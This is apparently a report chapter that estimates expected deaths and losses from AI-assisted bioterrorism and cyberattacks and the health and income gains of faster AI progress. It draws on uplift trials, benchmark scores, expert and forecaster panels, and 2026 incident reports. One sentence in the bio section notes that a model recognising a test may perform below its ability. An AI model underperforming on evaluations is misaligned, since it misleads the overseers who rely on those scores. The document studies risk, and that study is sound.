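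Of the 20 million STEM graduates, 1%, or 200,000, could make the virus without AI, and 26% of those, or 52,000, could also manage everything outside the laboratory. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, this group would carry out an attack about once every 640 years. With AI, 2.2 million could make the virus, and 572,000 of them could also manage the rest. If they were also twice as likely to try, there would be an attack every 29 years.

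There are far fewer biology PhDs than STEM graduates, but Righetti thinks each is ten times as likely to attempt an attack. They account for about three-quarters of attacks in the baseline but only a fifth with AI. Across all three groups, AI raises the annual chance of an attack from about 0.8% to 5.7%. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic rises from roughly 0.16% to 1.1%, close to the published results.

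The third row shows the shares who succeed, although Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who would be "caught or stopped". If that label were correct, the baseline would include about 300,000 capable people, but the published total is 89,000.

The row also stays the same in both versions, although one of the two thresholds is about planning. AI would help plotters avoid mistakes, but it would also help less able people get through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to make mistakes afterward. Righetti assumes the two effects roughly cancel.

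### The results

To show the uncertainty, Righetti gave each parameter a range, drew values at random 100,000 times and reported the median with a 90% range. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Multiplying the central values in the table gives about twice as many deaths, because a few very high draws pull a mean far above the median.

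At $8.75 million per statistical life, the 12,000 added deaths a year represent a loss of about $100 billion, before counting illness or economic damage. In a third version, AI or another technology also helps attackers find new viruses. This raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic to 30% and the deaths in an epidemic to 10 million. The annual probability rises to only 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000), which is 50,000 above the baseline.

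The ranges overlap so much that the top of the baseline range is higher than the central estimate with AI. The ratio between the two probabilities varies less than either probability does, because most of the uncertain parameters appear in both. If would-be attackers are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both probabilities would be ten times lower. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but the added risk would fall from 0.9 percentage points a year to 0.09.

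### How many would try

Righetti varied the STEM graduates' values one at a time. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when their laboratory success was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when their rate of attempts was raised to one per million. Raising both at once pushed expected deaths above 100,000. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes people more willing to attack as well as more able.

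In the table's AI-assisted version, the ten-point gain among STEM graduates alone raises the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. That gain is the only change the proposed trial would measure. Adding the assumed gains for PhDs and for everyone else raises the risk to about 0.7%. The remaining 0.4 points, nearly half of the added risk, come from the assumption that people without a biology doctorate would become twice as likely to try. Better odds of success could plausibly attract more plotters, but Righetti has no data on how many.

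Even the baseline rate of attempts rests on little evidence. One estimate came from reviewing past plots and judging which plotters would have chosen an epidemic if they could. This suggested about two people in 30 years, or 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. Another estimate assumed that such attempts are about as common as publicly listed plots by Americans to assassinate their president, which Righetti puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. That denominator is puzzling, because the US population accumulates 400 million person-years in little more than a year. If the 32 plots were spread over all Americans since 1945, the rate would be roughly fifty times lower.

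The rate may also be too low, because the police do not publicize every plot they stop. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of US attempts involving one well-known toxin is more than 30 times the public figure. Respondents to the 2025 biorisk study gave rates of up to 100 per million, which Righetti treated as an upper bound because some of them seemed to have misread the question. The final estimate for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, and probably only intelligence agencies could narrow that range much.

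### How many could succeed

The evidence on laboratory ability is better but still conflicting. Twelve experts consulted for an earlier study gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. Answers from the 2025 biorisk respondents implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti also roughly calculated the chances from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, and got 0.02% and 13%. The model uses 1% and 20% as compromises.

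Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and the survey that, of the attackers who put in a month of work, 32% would keep going for three months, 16% for six and 4% for two years. At present, about 85% of the STEM graduates who would succeed would work at it for at least six months. AI would therefore add most to the risk by helping people succeed before they give up, which would be hard for a chatbot to do.

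The same curve casts some doubt on the AI-assisted version. Righetti adds the ten percentage points from the imagined three-month trial directly to the STEM graduates' success rate. But organizers pay trial participants to turn up, while only a third of real attackers would keep trying for three months. Some of those attackers would continue beyond that and succeed later, which partly offsets the difference.

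The text adopts an operational rate of 50% for people without a biology doctorate, since anyone able to make a virus is probably unusually capable, but the tables use 26% in one place and 33% in another. Using 50% would raise the added risk to about 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly doubling it.

Of the other parameters, the headcounts are the most solid, because most of them come from US degree statistics. The 20% chance of an epidemic comes largely from private conversations with experts, and the surveyed forecasters were split between those confident that a suitable known virus exists and those confident that none does. Natural pandemics provide plenty of data on deaths, but an attacker's virus may not resemble the viruses that caused them.

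### The reviewers' estimates

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft of the model and entered their own ranges for each parameter. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's results. With AI, their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). By their figures, AI adds about 6,000 expected deaths a year, half as many as Righetti estimated.

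That is reasonable agreement for such an uncertain subject, but the reviewers had seen the author's numbers before giving their own. Their individual answers also differed so much that some of their ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. The six experts' medians are also a little odd, because they triple the annual probability, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but raise expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. With so few respondents, the medians for two questions can easily come from people with different views.

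The model's results also resemble the 0.3% and 1.5% from the 2025 biorisk study. This is weak confirmation, because Righetti used answers from that study to help set several of the parameters.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, of which Righetti was a senior author, reports the Active Site trial, the closest thing to a test of the laboratory threshold. Four of the 77 novices with access to mid-2025 models finished the trial's core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI, and the difference was not significant.

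Mid-2025 models probably did not cross the ten-point threshold, but the trial can't rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the top of that interval corresponds to about 17% with AI, a gain of just over ten points. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

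Some results suggested a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing human cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

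If the 6.6% and the 1.4 are both right, AI adds about 2.8 percentage points to STEM graduates' success. In Righetti's model, this adds roughly 0.09 points to the annual risk of an epidemic, a tenth of the published increase. Even that may be too high, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, all of which made success easier than in a complete project. But eight weeks is a short time to learn, so the estimate could also be too low.

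AI often gave participants wrong answers on the hardest design task. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models could fix the wrong answers, and practice or better interfaces could fix some of the other problems. The researchers advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

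In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Righetti notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and proposes repeating such trials every six months. Righetti argues that a trial may understate the danger, because participants can be slow to learn how to use AI and others may need months to build useful tools on top of a model. Righetti still thinks the result shows that current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

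Most evidence on newer models still comes from written tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored about 35%, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about 52%. When Anthropic tested how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but evaluators judged the next version slightly less helpful. These samples are small, and a model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability.

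AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. It would be a mistake to enter that result in the model as a fourfold increase in laboratory success.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues the opposite, that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire only through practice. It cites a terrorist who carried out complex chemical work alone, and argues that AI models from 2024 could put the necessary know-how into words. Active Site's trial is better evidence about ordinary novices, because it measured what people did with the advice. But it recruited students and other volunteers, whereas most of the successes in Righetti's model come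 from obsessive loners prepared to work for a year.

### What the model leaves out

Righetti's model excludes states, groups of more than five people, and agents that do not spread from person to person. Biological attacks by terrorists killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019. A lone attacker could not obtain enough of a non-contagious agent to kill as many people as an epidemic would, though a well-funded group might. The model also omits accidents, chemical weapons and attacks on crops, so Righetti suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level. The risk from lone attackers, however, could be well below the central figure.

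These omissions may be large, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected most major biological attacks to come from states. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends modeling each kind of attacker separately, because AI helps them in different ways. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment, so better information is more useful to them than to a person working alone. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. States may gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a large state program could matter more than a big improvement in an amateur's abilities.

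The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out how AI might reduce deaths in an epidemic. Its main AI-assisted version keeps deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million, although the same AI progress might bring faster vaccines and earlier detection.

### Other attempts

Anterola and colleagues start from nearly the same formula, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, but they decline to put numbers into it for biology. They note that analysts can check cybercrime estimates against records of real attacks. In biology, nobody has observed any of the three quantities, so a panel of experts can refine its guesses but cannot test them.

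They also split success into six stages. If an attacker must complete every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the stages' chances, so AI that helps only with the early, informational stages raises it little while the physical stages remain hard. This reasoning fits the novice trial, but it is less reassuring where an attacker has several routes through a stage. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of passing the stage, so a model with one route per stage understates the risk. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation is already weakening some of the physical barriers.

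Their caution is fair, but it applies more to the headline figure of 12,000 deaths than to Righetti's comparison of assumptions. Even a reader who rejects every central value can learn from the model that a ten-point gain measured in a trial would mean a much larger increase in risk if AI also led new people to attempt attacks.

Another alternative, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), also focuses on non-state novices. It proposes one score analogous to expected casualties per incident and another analogous to cumulative casualties. The first cannot replace an annual estimate because it omits how often incidents happen.

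An EU project may produce a fuller successor to this model. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research group FAR.AI will provide the EU's AI Office with threat models and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its partners include SecureBio and the risk-modeling group SaferAI, and GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modeling.

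## Expected losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Criminals break into computer systems every day, and police forces and insurers record part of the cost. A model of cyber risk can therefore start from real losses, unlike a model of engineered pandemics. But the records cover ordinary crime, so an analyst can learn little from them about an attack that disables a power grid.

### What cybercrime already costs

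Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Only 0.7% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% of those from larger companies. The larger companies made very few of the claims but nearly half of those above $5 million.

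Losses from cyberattacks were rising long before criminals had useful AI, so attributing all recent growth in cybercrime to AI would overstate its effect. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, report that the median annual loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. The most expensive tenth of incidents averaged more than $28 million in 2024, almost five times the 2008 level.

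### Nine attack scenarios

The risk-modeling group SaferAI published a detailed attempt to isolate AI's contribution in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. Each has the same form as Righetti's model of bioterrorism, with dollars in place of deaths:

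expected loss a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The baseline values, which describe attackers with no useful AI, come from police, government and industry data. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test the review, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

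To add AI to their model, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor in the model if AI could reliably solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking but usually failed at harder ones. AI "saturates" the benchmarks when it can reliably solve all the tasks.

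Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialties and used its answers for all nine scenarios.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025. They rose most in amateur phishing, where AI can research targets and write convincing personal messages. Expected losses were even higher at saturation. No single factor accounted for the increase across all the scenarios.

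The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted the AI of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline has a long upper tail.

### One scenario in numbers

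The human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, in which attackers use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and these attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it.

The baseline has 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers get through nine steps. Their chance of success at each step ranges from 50% to 90%, and their chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, of which four-fifths is the cost of recovery and the rest is ransom, averaged over all victims, including those who don't pay. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

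| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that saturates the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of the four | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

The last two columns multiply the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor, as the baseline does. SaferAI's own totals are much lower, at $103 million with the AI of 2025 and $196 million at saturation. Those totals are modes, the single most likely values of very lopsided distributions, while the baseline is a simple product, so the $1 million gap between the baseline and the 2025 total doesn't measure the losses AI added. In the table's rough like-for-like comparison, losses are about 2.5 times the baseline with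 the AI of 2025 and nearly six times at saturation. Most of the 2025 increase comes from a higher chance of success. At saturation, the larger number of groups also contributes substantially.

The uncertainty is far larger than these differences. With 2025 AI, the 90% range for the total is $9 million to $1.7 billion.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. They mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals may be too low as a result. The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark.

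The benchmarks also fit some of the factors poorly. The model uses Cybench scores to predict success in extracting a ransom, partly because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography, although a company's decision to pay probably depends more on its backups and insurance. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI concedes that some experts thought a task had little to do with the step they were estimating.

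Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the model is more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to strengthen first. The nine totals do not add up to a worldwide figure, because each scenario is narrow. The model also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, so it does not account for attacks that developers' safeguards prevent. But developers have released far more capable models since October 2025, so the saturation column is probably the better guide to late 2026.

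### Forecasts of reported losses

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast total losses reported to the FBI in 2031. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many respondents expected fraud to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalized messages.

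The difference between the scenarios is $24 billion a year, less than 0.1% of US GDP. At $10 million per statistical life, that loss is equivalent to 2,400 deaths a year, a fifth of the additional deaths from lone-wolf bioterrorism in Righetti's model.

That difference measures the effect of faster progress. The total effect of AI is probably larger, since criminals also use AI in the slow scenario. The forecasts may also be too low. If losses kept growing as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast in either scenario. Forecasters may expect growth to slow.

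The panel answered in May and June 2026, yet its forecasts of losses for that year differ by $6 billion between scenarios, with $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. Progress later in the decade can't cause crime in 2026, so the $24 billion, like the panel's catastrophe forecasts, partly reflects what respondents inferred from the scenario.

The FBI counts only the losses people report to it. Murray and colleagues cite worldwide damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the worldwide total would be $500 billion under slow progress and, like the FBI figure, 52% higher under rapid progress. The added loss would be $260 billion a year, well above Righetti's valuation of the added deaths from bioterrorism, which is roughly $100 billion. However, much of that $260 billion would be stolen money, which is transferred to criminals rather than destroyed.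 Few people would count the criminals' gains as a benefit of AI, but an economist would distinguish these transfers from the cost of rebuilding systems and the output lost while they are down.

### From lost money to lost lives

Fraud and ransomware rarely cause mass casualties. To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would have to disable something that millions depend on, such as electricity, payments or hospitals. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that severe incidents could disrupt large parts of the economy and the financial system. Insurers can use thousands of past claims to help predict the cost of separate break-ins, but those claims are a poor guide to the cost of an attack that hits many of an insurer's customers on the same day.

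One possible cause of these losses is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread across the world in 2017, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers develop similar worms that damage data. It notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm.

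In the largest of SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios, a state cuts power to about one million customers of a US electric utility, causing billions of dollars in direct losses. The state wants to damage public confidence without making retaliation certain. The risk of retaliation thus gives the attackers most capable of shutting down a grid a reason to stop well short of mass death, though it might not restrain a terrorist group.

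A blackout kills mostly indirectly, as medical equipment fails, homes become too hot or too cold, and ambulances arrive late. A blackout that cuts off one million customers affects about 2.5 million people, since most accounts serve a household. At the usual US death rate of about 9 per 1,000 a year, around 60 of them would die on an ordinary day. If a three-day blackout raised that rate by a quarter, an assumption used only for illustration, it would kill about 45 people. If each death is valued at $10 million, a $5 billion economic loss from the same blackout would be equivalent to 500 deaths, about ten times as many as the blackout would cause.

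At the same rate, a blackout would have to cover half the United States for about three months to kill 100,000 people. The death rate would rise as water, food and fuel ran short, so it could take much less time. An estimate of deaths from a grid attack therefore depends heavily on how quickly engineers could restore power, which tests of an AI model's hacking ability do not measure.

LEAP's forecast of a major "harm event" is much higher than any of the pandemic estimates, but it covers much smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Together these answers imply a risk of about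 4% a year.

If every such event killed exactly 50 people, a 4% annual chance would mean two expected deaths a year. If every one instead caused exactly $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, equivalent to 400 deaths. The event also might not involve misuse. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned deliberate weaponization of AI and transportation accidents. The 62% figure is good evidence that experts expect serious trouble from AI, but it is not an estimate of the probability of a mass-casualty cyberattack.

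### The record of autumn 2026

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In the terms of SaferAI's model, AI seems to have raised the number of attempts more than the chance of succeeding against a well-defended target.

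Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of reports does not show how much the victims lost or how many attacks would have happened without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), recommends a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. Such data would help researchers estimate AI's share of attacks.

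From January to mid-November 2026, researchers and companies also recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that an attacker might use, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

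The steady share is only partly reassuring. It implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, and if the total has more than doubled at a constant share, so has the number exploited. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later. Still, most of the flaws that AI has helped uncover have not led to known attacks, so the number of recorded vulnerabilities is a poor measure of harm.

A discovery announced on December 5 could matter more for systemic risk. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

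Banks, hospitals and utilities often rely on the same algorithms, so a practical attack on one algorithm could expose many organizations at once. The two companies are keeping their methods secret, which gives everyone time to switch to other algorithms. But they made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third developer could do the same. The discoveries are evidence of a new route to a systemic attack, though not yet of any loss.

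### What defenders gain

A model that can find software flaws for criminals can also find them for the software's developers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess a model, because many cyber capabilities are useful for both attack and defense. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

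Defenders have a large advantage because a single repair can protect every user who installs it, but they are often slow to make and install repairs. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals can often exploit a flaw within a week of the patch's release, while 10% of devices may remain unpatched after four months.

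SaferAI's model leaves out any improvement in defenses, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Its estimates are therefore of gross losses. The net harm is the loss when both attackers and defenders have AI minus the loss when neither does, plus any extra spending on security.

The ransomware example shows how much the omission could matter. Because attackers must get through nine steps, small defensive improvements at each one compound. If defenders used AI to cut attackers' chances by about 10% at every step, they would cancel the increase from 2025's AI. Canceling the increase at saturation would take cuts of about 18%. Nobody has shown that defenders can make such cuts, and BIS considers it an open question whether the recent jump in AI's cyber capabilities will help or harm security overall.

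The gains will also be uneven. Pain and Romanosky note that many incidents still begin with weak passwords, unpatched software and other basic failures, which organizations could have fixed without AI. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff will benefit less from a flaw-finding model than Microsoft will. Total losses from cybercrime could therefore fall while the risk of a lethal attack rises.

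## The health and income gains from continued AI progress

Most of the benefits people hope for from AI are in medicine and the wider economy rather than computer security. The LEAP panel forecast some of these benefits between June 16 and July 7, 2026, soon after it forecast catastrophes and cybercrime, and it used the same slow and rapid scenarios. Its forecasts of benefits and harms are therefore easier to compare than most published estimates.

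### Fewer deaths and longer lives

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. By these forecasts, deaths fall by about a third even with slow progress, and rapid progress prevents another 1.15 million in 2050. Superforecasters and members of the public expect a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

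Preventing those 1.15 million deaths is worth $11.5 trillion at $10 million per statistical life, $3.1 trillion at the OECD's world figure, and a little over $1 trillion at the OECD's figure for low- and middle-income countries, where most of the victims live. If preventing each death adds 40 years of life, the gain is 46 million life-years, or about two days for everyone alive.

US life expectancy is now 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. These are period life expectancies, the average lifetime of people who face that year's death rates at every age. The ten-year gap is large, since the United States gained about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. If a life-year is worth $250,000, which is $10 million spread over 40 remaining years, ten more years are worth $2.5 million per person. But those years come at the end of life, about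 80 years away for a newborn, and the British Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for health reduces their value to 30% of that amount.

Some of this gain may not need new medicine. A few respondents pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer, and argued that the United States could catch up. Many respondents expected the gains to be uneven across income groups.

### Faster growth

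Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. For emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, the median expert expects about 6%. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual path to development.

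Economists expect less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year for 2045–2049. Every group forecast higher growth when asked to assume rapid progress, and the paper summarizes the experts' forecasts as around 4%. The table combines company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

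| Group | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–2049 | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

The typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 1% or lower even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

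Other estimates vary even more. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that near-term adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite models in which AI automates both research and production, and growth keeps accelerating. Acemoglu's estimate is for much weaker AI, so it is a poor guide to the rapid scenario.

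Total income also does not show who receives it. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of the decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so the gain in welfare would be smaller than the gain in GDP suggests.

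### What GDP leaves out

People can value a free or cheap service far more than they pay for it, and GDP misses the difference. Economists estimate this difference by asking how much money people would accept to give up the service for a while. The median LEAP expert estimated that the average American chatbot user would require about $450 a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year, to give up chatbots, and $1,500 a month in 2030 if progress is rapid. In 2019 experiments, the figure was $17,530 a year for search engines and $3,648 for digital maps, though the methods differed.

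These sums are hard to add to the gains from growth. Some people value chatbots because they earn more with them, and GDP already counts those earnings. A minority of heavy users who value chatbots very highly also pulls up the average. In a pause, users would lose only the extra value of better models.

Forecasters doubt that these gains will make people much more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups of forecasters expect about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advances. This is a serious reason to discount the income gains, but a weaker reason to discount the health gains, because the average covers only people who are alive. Someone saved by a malaria treatment may enjoy 50 more years without changing the average.

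### The cost of arriving a year late

Suppose that a pause puts off the rapid path by one year, while ordinary medical progress continues as in the slow scenario. Let G be the number of deaths from the three diseases that rapid progress prevents in a given year. After the delay, each year gets the previous year's G instead of its own. The extra deaths by 2050 are therefore

[G(2027) − G(2026)] + [G(2028) − G(2027)] + … + [G(2050) − G(2049)] = G(2050) − G(2026)

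The terms in between cancel, so if G is zero in 2026, a one-year delay causes 1.15 million additional deaths by 2050, whether the gap grows early or late. If it grows steadily, the delay adds about 48,000 deaths a year, and at the 1.5% health rate the total is equivalent to 960,000 deaths today. The same method works for US life expectancy. If that gap grows steadily to ten years by 2100, it widens by about seven weeks a year, so a one-year delay would leave life expectancy about seven weeks lower throughout the century.

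For income, suppose that the US economy grows 3.5% a year on the rapid path and 2.5% otherwise, as the median economist expects for the late 2040s. (The true gap is probably a little wider, because the 2.5% already includes some chance of rapid progress.) A delay lowers growth by one percentage point only once, but it leaves income about 1% lower in every later year. With GDP at $31 trillion, the loss starts at $310 billion a year and grows with the economy. Discounted at 3.5%, the losses total $7.2 trillion by 2050, equivalent to 720,000 deaths at $10 million each.

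The 3.5% discount rate is based on incomes growing by 2%. If they grow by 3.5%, the rate becomes 5% and the loss falls to $6.0 trillion. The loss depends much more on how much AI adds to growth. If it adds only Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points, a year's delay costs less than $0.5 trillion.

### A gain lost for good

A pause might also become permanent, or last so long that the people who would have benefited die before it ends. In that case the country stays on the slower path, and the loss each year is the whole gap between the paths. The table assumes that the gap in deaths starts in 2026 and grows steadily.

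| Loss by 2050 | Rapid path one year late | Rapid path never reached |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 1.15 million | 14.4 million |
| The same deaths, discounted at 1.5% | 0.96 million | 11.3 million |
| US income, discounted at 3.5% | $7.2 trillion | $84 trillion |

By 2050, permanently losing rapid progress would lead to about 12 times as many additional deaths as delaying it by one year, and the ratio keeps rising afterward. The ratio also depends on when rapid progress would start saving more lives. If it saved nobody from these diseases before 2041, a permanent loss would lead to 6.3 million additional deaths by 2050 instead of 14.4 million.

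Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore matters. A 5% chance that a planned one-year pause never ends would raise expected deaths by 2050 from 1.15 million to 1.8 million.

These figures all assume that AI would follow the rapid path without a delay. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave that path only a 14% chance on average. At that probability, the expected loss from a year's delay falls to about 160,000 lives and $1.0 trillion. This excludes any losses from delay in the moderate scenario, which the economists thought most likely.

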